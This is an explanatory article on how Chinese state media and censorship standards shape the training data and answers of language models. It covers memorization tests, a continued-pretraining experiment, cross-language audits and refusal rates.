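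The study is reasonable evidence that the script affects answers on sensitive subjects, but weaker evidence that censorship is the cause. Ordinary nouns can control for general differences in style or the amount of training text, but not for political opinion, which may differ between Taiwan and the mainland even without censorship.

### What Chinese rules remove before training

A Chinese-made model's training data may have further gaps, because developers in China have to filter what they collect. The main requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

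Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. There is a second check after collection. A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The standard lists 29 kinds of banned content. They include inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image, but also age discrimination and copyright infringement, so a source can fail for non-political reasons.

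The 5% limit applies to whole sources. If 6% of a forum's pages break the rules, the developer can't use the other 94% either. Developers must still filter all data from sources that pass before training on it. Under the official assessment method, someone inspects at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer's list of banned keywords should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

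Developers who use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. The standard's Chinese term for "foreign" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which produce much of the uncensored writing in Chinese.

The 5% limit is older than the standard. An October 2023 draft would have blacklisted any source above it, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The standards committee issued a final technical document in February 2024, which became the basis for the national standard. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended and not binding in itself. But the binding 2023 Interim Measures require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under the 2024 document, which ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative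 Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, developers were to assess themselves against its requirements when they registered. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

A companion standard from SAMR, China's market regulator, took effect on the same day and deals only with training data (*Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data*, 2025). CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that "safety" in an earlier draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

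It is unclear how strictly developers follow these rules. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the more demanding parts of the main standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. There is some evidence of pressure, though it comes from the internet regulator, which had an obvious interest in reporting success. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's report that after a 2025 campaign the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for crawling.

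At least one author in China also wants the state to supply approved text. In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, an article from the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Li Dong (李栋, 2024) calls for an open national corpus with the correct political direction, partly to win influence over international opinion. The national corpus that officials unveiled in July 2026, however, is for scientific research, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026).

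### Missing text or a trained refusal

A Chinese-made model may also avoid a subject that its corpus covers well, because its developer trained it to. The main standard recommends testing a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second group must cover China's political system, image and history. To comply, a developer therefore has to make the model give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than refuse them all. A slanted answer could therefore come from either the corpus or post-training, while a stock refusal is clearer evidence of post-training.

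Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. (CEIAS gives the range for the Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.) The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. They had presumably learned much of their Chinese from the same censored web, so gaps in that web can't by themselves explain the Chinese models' high refusal rates. However, some of the refusals may have reflected a lack of knowledge, because Pan and Xu's keywords for detecting refusals include the Chinese for "I do not know".

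Wrong answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. A model trained on almost no text about him might make this error, but so might a model whose post-training steered it away from the facts.

Pan and Xu offer another argument that the training text isn't the whole explanation. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if they were trained on censored Chinese text, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This argument will be weaker for newer models if their developers follow the current standard, which requires them to filter text in every language.

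The second argument is that Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models refused because they were technically worse. This doesn't rule out a censored corpus as the cause. Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by checking that information on them was available through Baidu's search engine, so a censored corpus should cover them well too.

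Release dates offer a little more evidence. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The Chinese web can't have changed much in the following months, so a sudden rise in refusals would suggest that developers were responding to the rules. But ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

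A better test compares the finished model with its base model, the version after pretraining and before post-training. An investigator could give the base model the opening of an encyclopedia article about Liu Xiaobo. If it continues with his Nobel Prize and the finished model refuses to discuss him, the information was in the corpus and post-training suppressed it. If the base model makes up a biography even when given several different openings, the corpus probably contained little about him. Many developers don't release their base models. Some also add example conversations late in pretraining, so even a base model may have learned to refuse.

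Results also depend on whether the investigator tests the model itself or an online service. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues argue in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that training a model to avoid banned content is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law on its own, which gives companies a reason to add separate filters. Pan and Xu found that some questions made Ernie Bot's website suggest a new topic and erase the conversation. Running a downloaded model avoids such filters. *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when run this way, so the cause was at least partly in the model.

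If a Chinese base model can't produce any facts about a subject, either censors kept the text off the web or the developer filtered it out. A foreign base model can help to distinguish these causes, because its developer collected text from the Chinese web without following Chinese rules. If the foreign model can produce the facts, the text was available and the Chinese developer may have removed it. A local protest that only Chinese-language sources reported would suit this test better than Liu Xiaobo, since a model could have learned about him from English text.

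None of these comparisons can show whether a favourable answer comes from extra official text or from missing criticism, because both make answers more favourable. Researchers could isolate the effect of the missing text by continuing to pretrain two copies of a base model, one on archived versions of deleted articles and the other on surviving articles from the same sites and dates.

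## Testing whether a model has learned the text and whether it changes answers

Waight and colleagues tested three GPT models and two Claude models for memorization of official Chinese text. They also used continued pretraining on a model with public weights to find out whether such text changes a model's answers.

### Completing official phrases

Models can reproduce so little of their training text that a test on random passages would nearly always fail. Larger models are more likely to succeed, and so are tests on passages that the corpus repeats many times. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for wording that is common in Chinese state-coordinated media and unusual elsewhere. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that picks a few useful predictors from a very large number, to find the 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best identify a document as state-coordinated. For comparison,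 they selected another 1,000 sequences typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX, excluding any page with even a modest overlap with the official articles.

The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a sequence and asked it to continue. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero, so that the model would nearly always choose the most probable next token. They cut the answer to the length of the real ending and counted the edits (characters to replace, add or delete) needed to turn one into the other. The score is then

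normalized edit distance = edits / number of characters in the longer text

Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1. A phrase counted as memorized if the score was below 0.4.

One official phrase, from the stock announcement of a corrupt official's disgrace, accuses the person of breaking party discipline and of still not stopping after the party's 18th congress. The second half of the phrase has 16 Chinese characters. The model's version left out the character for "still" and added one character at the end. Those two edits give a ratio of 2/16, or 0.125, which is low enough for the phrase to count as memorized.

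A completion can also pass when its meaning differs from the original. Another official phrase describes countries that want to speed up their development while keeping their independence. In the model's version, they want to develop while keeping their distinctive culture. Correcting this takes seven edits in 19 characters, a ratio of 0.37, so the completion still counts as a match.

Two research assistants checked the 0.4 limit on 110 pairs of real endings and completions from an earlier version of the test. The share of pairs they judged to be copies fell considerably above 0.4. A limit of 0.2, which would exclude the example about distinctive culture, roughly halves the memorization rate.

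With the 0.4 limit, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the phrases from other web pages.

They leave out refusals, which averaged 63 official phrases and 40 web phrases per model. The Claude models in particular often declined because a phrase seemed politically sensitive or might be under copyright. Leaving refusals out makes sense because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the phrase, and it makes little difference on average. If a model refused 63 phrases and completed 9.6% of the rest, counting the refusals as failures would lower its rate to 9.0%.

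Some of the 1,000 phrases overlap. In the random selection of memorized phrases that Waight and colleagues print, two of the official ones are the same slogan shifted by one word. A model that has learned the slogan will probably complete both, so the real margins of error are probably wider than the published ones, which are based on the number of phrases.

### Guesses, slogans and whole articles

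A completed phrase would mean little if the Chinese language allowed only one way to finish it. To check this, Waight and colleagues searched a 5% sample of the Chinese part of CulturaX for each ten-word opening and recorded how it continued. They then calculated the entropy of the endings:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of cases with each ending, and the sum covers all endings. If an opening always continues the same way, H is 0. The median H was 0.836 for official phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

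A value of 0.836 is still low, roughly what two equally common endings would give. But a model trained without such phrases would have no information about which endings are usual, so a near-exact completion is still good evidence that the wording was in its training data.

The comparison phrases are an odd control. Judging by the published examples, many are website boilerplate, such as the news portal Sina's disclaimer that publishing an article doesn't imply agreement with it. Their openings also appeared far more often in the sample, a median of 3,469 times against 89 for those of the official phrases. If the commercial corpora resembled CulturaX, the models should have completed the boilerplate more often than the official phrases. Perhaps the developers removed the boilerplate before training. A better control would be official phrases that first appeared after a model's training ended,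 since the model could complete those only by guessing.

We can't tell from a perfect completion alone where a model learned a slogan. One model exactly completed a slogan that tells party members to follow Xi Jinping Thought, strengthen the "four consciousnesses" and achieve the "two upholds". But foreign newspapers and academic articles also quote such slogans, as do critics making fun of them.

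Waight and colleagues therefore also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The models produced 50 near-copies of 37 different passages: 26 came from Claude 3 Opus, 10 from GPT-3.5 Instruct, 9 from GPT-4o, 4 from GPT-4 and 1 from Claude 3 Sonnet. Even Opus produced near-copies for only 0.4% of the passages, but the researchers wanted to show that the models had learned from whole articles, not to estimate how many.

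Some of the 50 examples are convincing. Opus made no mistakes in reproducing more than fifty characters of a passage about training legal officials. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Opus all continued a 2015 report of an interest-rate cut with the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits.

Some apparent examples of memorization are weaker evidence than they look. In at least four cases, the text the model had to recall was already in the prompt, because the article's first sentence repeated the photo caption above it. In another, the prompt gave one presidential order enacting a law, and the passage continued with a second order in the same format. GPT-4 copied the format and scored 0.18, even though it named the Data Security Law instead of the deed tax law. Anyone repeating this test should first remove passages whose endings mostly repeat their beginnings.

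The remaining cases still show that some long official passages, or close copies of them, were in the training text. They don't show that the text came from a newspaper's own site, but that hardly matters for establishing whether official wording reached the model.

The researchers also repeated the main test with 30-word sequences. Rates were lower overall, but most models again completed official phrases at a higher rate than other phrases. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with a slightly lower rate for official phrases.

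*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, describes a rerun with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It reports higher match rates for newer and larger models, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The new models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, which gave them more chances of a match, and the researchers now look for the best match anywhere in the answer. They also instructed the new models, but not the old ones, to continue the text without commenting on it. Comparing official and other phrases within one model avoids these problems, and official phrases still had higher match rates in that comparison.

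### Adding official news to a model

To find out whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that was already old when they ran the experiment in 2024. It suited the experiment because its developers had used very little Chinese text, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. Adding official text to a model that had already learned a lot of it might have changed little, even if the earlier text had a large effect.

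Choosing a model with little Chinese text in its corpus also has a disadvantage, because the model has little to offset the Chinese text it is trained on next. The same articles would probably have less influence on a model that had already learned from many millions of Chinese pages.

The researchers gave each copy of the model a different set of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, or a random sample of CulturaX pages with little or no overlap with official text.

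Each scripted article had an unscripted counterpart from the same year, of similar length and on the same topic. But the topics were as broad as "local politics", so the two articles may not have reported the same event. Some of the difference between the two copies could therefore come from the articles' subjects rather than from who wrote them. The CulturaX pages were similar to the scripted articles only in length, and many presumably had nothing to do with politics.

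Waight and colleagues trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most about 33 million tokens in total, and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They often call these examples documents, but each news set had only 41,517 articles, so they must have used some articles more than once or split long ones into several examples.

The original model and every saved version then received the same post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English. This step alone therefore can't explain a difference between their answers.

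The researchers then asked each version 144 Chinese-language questions about China. The questions came from a few templates, such as whether a particular leader was a dictator or whether the courts were trustworthy. For each question, GPT-4o served as a model judge, comparing the further-trained version's answer with the original's and choosing the one more favourable to China. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the further-trained version won. It would be about 50% if the training had made no difference.

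### How much the answers changed

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%, or about 115 of the 144 questions. For a rate of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 144) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points either way. The result is therefore well above 50%. But this margin treats the questions as independent, and many differ only in the name of a leader or an institution. It also doesn't include the variation that would appear if someone repeated the training with the articles in a different order.

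Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the change therefore comes from training on any Chinese text, possibly because people writing in Chinese think better of China, with or without state influence. The CulturaX pages may also repeat the government's arguments in words that the matching method can't detect, or the model may just have become better at writing Chinese.

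The difference between the two kinds of news is the more interesting result, since both came from state-controlled newspapers. It suggests that the government's own articles have an effect beyond that of the newspapers' other coverage. However, GPT-4o compared each version's answers only with those of the original model. Comparing the scripted and unscripted versions directly would have tested this better. With 144 questions per version, a gap of a few points between two win rates could easily be due to chance.

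The win rate also doesn't measure the size of a change, because a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a reversed verdict. Waight and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge each answer individually on whether it reflected positively on China. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

The paper also includes full translations of some answers. The table summarizes how the original model and the three final versions answered two of the questions.

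| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. | To a certain extent. They follow the law, and there is monitoring of the results. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democratic country, and its socialist system reflects the people's democracy. | Yes. The government supervises voting strictly and punishes misconduct severely. |
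| Unscripted news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. | Yes, but the government may influence results, and many rules are unfair. |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. | Yes. Voting is free, and China has a multi-party system. |

On the first question, training on scripted news changed the model's answer from a plain "yes" to the government's own argument. The pattern is less clear on the second question. The version trained on unscripted news gave arguably the most critical answer of the four, and the version trained on ordinary web pages made a false claim that favours the government. A few striking answers therefore don't reliably show how the versions answer on average. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the project's website, has more examples, so readers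 can check whether they agree with GPT-4o's choices.

Training made the model's answers about China more favorable, but its answers about five other countries, including Germany and the United States, changed much less. This suggests that training did not simply make the model more polite about every government. The effect was also weaker when the researchers asked about China in English.

### Why a commercial model may respond differently

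A serious limitation is that the added documents came last in pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence because training on it partly overwrites what the model learned before. The first 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, while the corpus for Olmo 3 has 5.9 trillion. The result therefore doesn't show that a government could get the same effect by slipping 6,400 articles into a corpus of that size. Good Authority advises caution in interpreting the result for this reason.

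The training mixture was also unrealistic, because one copy of the model was given only scripted news, whereas official wording appears in 1.64% of Chinese-language pages in CulturaX. Scripted news is also more tightly controlled than most government-influenced text, so an average state-media article might have less effect.

Real corpora contain much more official text than the experiment did. CulturaX has about 3.1 million matching documents, nearly 500 times as many as the experiment's first 6,400 examples. But those documents are spread through a much larger corpus, so the experiment can't show how much they would influence a model. To find out, researchers could mix official articles into ordinary Chinese text at realistic proportions and train several small models from scratch. They would still have to assume that large models respond the same way.

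The training method was also different from ordinary pretraining. To save computing power, Waight and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. If W is one of these tables, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables, and training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. At rank 32, the setting in the main experiment, B has 5,000 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they have 320,000 weights, about 1.3% as many as W.

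LoRA trains so few weights that it may limit how much the model learns from the articles, and so produce a smaller effect than full training would. But the size of the added tables doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers reduced the rank to 8, which leaves a quarter as many weights to train, the main results hardly changed.

Post-training mattered more. When the researchers translated its instructions and answers into Chinese, all three kinds of added text had less effect on answers in Chinese. Commercial developers probably post-train their models in many languages and with far more than 6,706 examples, so they may remove some of the slant without trying to. The main experiment therefore probably overstates how much would remain after such training.

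The researchers also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. Scripted news again made its answers about China more favourable, so the result doesn't depend on one old model. However, the replication used the same LoRA settings and again added the news last.

The commercial models have learned official wording, but nobody outside the companies can remove it and see what changes. Llama 2 became more favourable after training on official news, but under conditions that no commercial developer would use. It is reasonable to infer that official text has some effect on the commercial models too, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how large that effect is.

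### Evidence from other political text

An experiment on American-style political divisions also found that the choice of training text matters. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), open models debated political questions with simulated users. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position.

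The researchers then trained models further on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI produces with its Grok model. They used articles on the same 52,304 subjects from each, so a difference in subjects can't explain the result. The preference for left-leaning users could largely disappear or even reverse, depending on the training text.

This matching is closer than in the Chinese experiment, where paired articles might share only a broad topic. But the study measured which users a model agrees with, not how it describes a government, and neither encyclopedia is state media. The models had probably already learned much of Wikipedia, so Grokipedia would have given them more new text. As with Llama 2, the models were trained on the added text after their original pretraining.

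Evidence from models with ordinary pretraining avoids the problem of text added at the end, but it is only correlational. Ceron and colleagues examined the corpora of three open models for their stance on eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state. For each issue they calculated

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice services, varying the wording and repeating each statement many times. The stances in the corpora correlated strongly with those in the answers, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the base models already showed this correlation, so post-training can't be its only source.

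This result fits the idea that models pick up political positions from pretraining text. But the study covered only eight issues, and the positions in the pretraining corpora were very similar on them. The study therefore can't show that a model trained on a corpus with different politics would have given different answers.

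## Comparing a model's answers in different languages

Anyone can ask a commercial model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. A model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question, so official Chinese text should affect its answers in Chinese most. American models do describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Press control is only one possible reason, and ruling out the others is harder than finding the difference.

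### Hiding the language from the judge

An investigator might ask a model "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?" in English and again in Chinese. A judge who read the two answers in their original languages would know which was which, and might expect the Chinese one to be more favorable. Waight and colleagues therefore translated each answer into the other language. The judge saw both answers in English or both in Chinese, without labels, and chose the one that reflected more positively on the leader, institution or country.

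Translated text often reads awkwardly, so a judge comparing a model's English and Chinese answers may prefer whichever one wasn't translated. This favors the English answer when both are shown in English and the Chinese answer when both are shown in Chinese. Showing each pair in both languages and averaging the results should cancel most of this bias.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that occur in only one direction, as when a translator softens criticism from Chinese to English but not the reverse. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can change a text's stance. The questions need checking too, since some of Waight and colleagues' English questions use "regime", which sounds more hostile than its Chinese counterpart, *zhengquan*.

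The last step is to repeat the comparison for countries where the theory predicts no gap. If the Chinese answers are also more favorable to Britain, the model may just be more polite in Chinese. This control also helps account for the effect of loaded words such as "regime", because the questions about Britain contain them too.

### Nine raters, then a model judge

Waight and colleagues first ran a preregistered experiment with human judges. In November 2023, they collected GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. Nine research assistants, fluent in Chinese and familiar with China's politics, judged which answer in each pair was more positive. They had no written definition of "more positive" and guessed when they saw no difference.

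On average, 75.3% of the raters chose the Chinese-prompted answer when the question was about China. For the control questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. However, most raters chose the Chinese-prompted answer on some control questions and the English-prompted answer on others. This variation is not surprising, since the control questions covered Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as well as Joe Biden.

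The researchers then used models as judges, which allowed them to ask 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers, and Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers. For questions about China, the judge chose the Chinese-prompted answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The stronger model from each company had the larger gap, but with only two companies, this may be a coincidence.

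Across the models, answers about the United States and the United Kingdom were not consistently more favourable in one language, though GPT-4o's answers about the United States were somewhat more favourable in Chinese. Several models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with rates from 53.5% to 77.8%. This fits an influence from official text better than simple national pride, because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, while Chinese writers have no patriotic reason to praise Kim Jong Un.

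### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot whether the central bank is democratic, so Waight and colleagues also looked at real conversations in WildChat, a collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. They hand-checked 1,003 Chinese-language conversations that contained political keywords and found 98 about Chinese politics. This suggests that about 1.7% of all Chinese-language conversations in the collection are about Chinese politics.

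Of the 98 users' requests, 46 were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or something for work, and 29 were for information or an opinion. One user asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, the former premier. If chatbots spread a slant, much of it may therefore reach people in essays and reports they don't know a model wrote.

The researchers repeated their audit with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. Again, every model they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

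WildChat users are volunteers, and some contributed many conversations, so the sample may not represent Chinese speakers who use ChatGPT. The English prompts were translations of questions that Chinese speakers had written, so the audit estimates what those users would have read if they had asked in English. It provides little information about what English speakers usually ask. It does show that the researchers' blunt questions didn't cause the gap.

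### Newer models and DeepSeek

By the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired most of the models it tested. The project's website has a rerun, *Model Audit*, with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine answered more favourably about China in Chinese. A panel of six models judged the answers, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one judge.

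The rerun also treats refusals differently. In the original audit, the judge compared refusals with answers like any other text, and the refusal usually lost. A model that declined to discuss Xi in English but answered in Chinese would seem to favour China in Chinese, even if its answer was neutral. The rerun leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. This is sensible, but it removes 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the removed questions are probably the most sensitive ones. An investigator should report the refusal rate in each language next to the win rate.

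DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between its Chinese and English answers about China. The Chinese-prompted answers scored 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no preference. But its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English it called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the government's own term. A language comparison alone would make this model look more balanced than most competitors.

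Detecting a slant that is present in both languages requires comparing different models in the same language. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English and in Chinese. Its answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o's were more favourable to the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Chinese regulation could explain much of this difference.

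*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, puts the nine newer models on a common scale. It treats each model in each language as a separate player, which makes 18 players, and fits a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. Each player gets a strength *s*, and the estimated probability that player *i* gives a more favourable answer than player *j* is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

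The rerun puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds at about 40 times those of the average model, so it would win 40/41, or about 98%, of its comparisons against an average model with a strength of 1. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model kept its pro-government positions on Chinese issues however the researchers prompted it.

### Asking models to agree or disagree

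Researchers had found differences between languages well before the *Nature* paper. *Political biases and inconsistencies in bilingual GPT models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2024) found that GPT's answers in English and Chinese agreed less on Chinese politics than on American politics. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared chatbots' answers in Russian, Ukrainian and English and found large differences in what they withheld or got wrong. *We're Cooked!* (2026) summarizes earlier work on territorial disputes, which found that models tended to favour the claims of the country whose language the question was in.

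Models tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which weakens many such audits. If a model agrees more readily in Chinese, its answers to statements that praise China will seem to reveal a slant. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by asking each question in two opposite forms. One statement is that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed statement is that it would do more to undermine stability.

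The model chooses between strong agreement (2), agreement (1), disagreement (−1) and strong disagreement (−2). If *a* is the score for the pro-American statement and *r* the score for the reversed one, the model's stance is

(a − r) / 2

The scale runs from −2, the most pro-Chinese position, to 2, the most pro-American. A model that agrees with both the pro-American and the pro-Chinese statement gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so a tendency to agree with any statement cancels out. A model that agrees with the pro-American statement and strongly disagrees with the pro-Chinese one gets (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

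The current version of the study covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one, on seven disputes between China and the United States. All 11 models' answers were more favourable to China's side in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.06). When Guey and colleagues asked the same questions in Portuguese as a control, the average shift was only 0.12 points, and three models' answers didn't move towards China at all. Switching from English to another language therefore doesn't by itself explain most of the Mandarin shift. Portuguese is a fairly weak control, though, because it shares an alphabet and many words with English.

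The averages combine quite different changes, as these examples from the study's results show.

| Model | Dispute | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sanctions over Xinjiang | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Defence of Taiwan | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | South China Sea | 0.20 | −1.79 |
| Grok 4.3 | Defence of Taiwan | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | Belt and Road Initiative | 1.23 | 0.00 |
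| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sanctions over Xinjiang | −1.68 | −1.98 |

In Mandarin, Grok reversed its position on the South China Sea and became almost as pro-Chinese as possible. But on Taiwan, Grok and Claude were more pro-American in Mandarin, although Taiwan is one of the subjects the Chinese government controls most tightly. DeepSeek could hardly move further because it was already near the end of the scale.

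On the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, GPT-4o mini took a pro-American position in English but averaged zero in Mandarin, so it lost that position without adopting China's. The model never refused or gave a neutral answer on this topic, so the zero must come from answers that pointed in opposite directions. Most likely it agreed with both statements.

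Models in this study choose from fixed options, so the results provide little evidence about the tone of an ordinary answer. The study also uses only one pair of statements for each dispute. Taking China's side in a trade dispute also isn't the same as approving of its government.

### Thirty-seven other countries

If press control causes the gap, other governments that control the press should benefit from it too. To test this, Waight and colleagues chose 37 language-exclusive countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. To identify and exclude languages that GPT-4o handled poorly, they translated 108 questions into each language and back and measured how much the meaning had changed.

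The researchers measured press freedom by averaging the 2022 and 2023 scores from the index of Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists. Six countries fell into the worst category: India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Six were in the best: Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania. Another 16 were in the middle category.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 4,941 questions about these countries, about 134 per country, in both English and the country's own language. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models were if anything more critical in the local language.

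The trend held with five other measures of media control. It was weakest for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. This makes sense, because a government that can block websites may not do so, and Haiti's press is not very free even though its government has little capacity to censor the internet.

Most of the evidence comes from questions about institutions, such as courts and local elections, which make up 84 of the 135 questions for a typical country. Questions about leaders showed much smaller differences. Waight and colleagues attribute this to the Claude models' tendency to avoid judging politicians. Their choice of leaders may also have contributed. In most countries they asked about two people in power and two opposition figures, and the judge chose the answer more favourable to the country. It isn't clear how praise for a jailed opposition leader should count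 under that rule.

The 70% rule also doesn't guarantee that the government dominates what people write in a language. South Africa is in the sample because of Afrikaans, which only a minority of South Africans speak at home.

Neither China nor Russia is among the 37. China passes the 70% test because about 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live on the mainland, but the researchers had already used China to develop the theory. Russia presumably fails the test because so many Russian speakers live in other former Soviet countries. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about Russia, or about countries that share Arabic, Spanish or French with many others.

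The project's rerun, *Cross-National Audit*, shows the same relationship in newer models. Good Authority presents the GPT-5.5 results for 38 countries because the rerun adds China as a reference point. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, so leaving out refusals hardly affects its result. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, and only one model judged its answers, so its results deserve less weight.

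### Vaccination schedules

Waight and colleagues also tested whether official text with no political purpose has a similar effect. They collected 1,128 official recommendations on when children in 59 countries should receive particular vaccine doses. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, for the right age in months.

The models most often gave the American age, whatever the language. The researchers therefore focused on the 487 recommendations that differ from the American ones. They estimated that GPT-4o would give a country's recommended age 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 16.8% if 98% did.

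A health ministry seems to have more influence on a model's answers when few people elsewhere write in its language. This supports the idea that any institution can affect a model by publishing a lot of uniform text. But the effect is modest, since even in the most exclusive languages about five answers in six didn't match the local schedule. The pattern may also arise because some languages reveal where the user lives. A question in Icelandic almost certainly comes from someone in Iceland, so a helpful model should give the Icelandic schedule, while a question in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries.

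### Other explanations for the gap

National feeling probably doesn't fully explain why models can be more favourable to a government when answering in its country's language. People may write more warmly about their own country even without censorship. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* suggests, for example, that Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, and Greek documents Greece's. But answers about Sweden are generally no more favourable in Swedish than in English. In the continued-pretraining experiment, scripted news also made Llama 2 more favourable to China than ordinary Chinese web pages did.

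The cross-national result might still come as much from criticism in free countries as from praise in unfree ones. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between newspapers creates demand for negative news. A model that learned Norwegian from such newspapers might well criticize Norway's government more. This would still be an effect of press freedom, but it wouldn't require propaganda. The comparison also can't separate sincere support for a government from the caution of people who know that criticism is dangerous.

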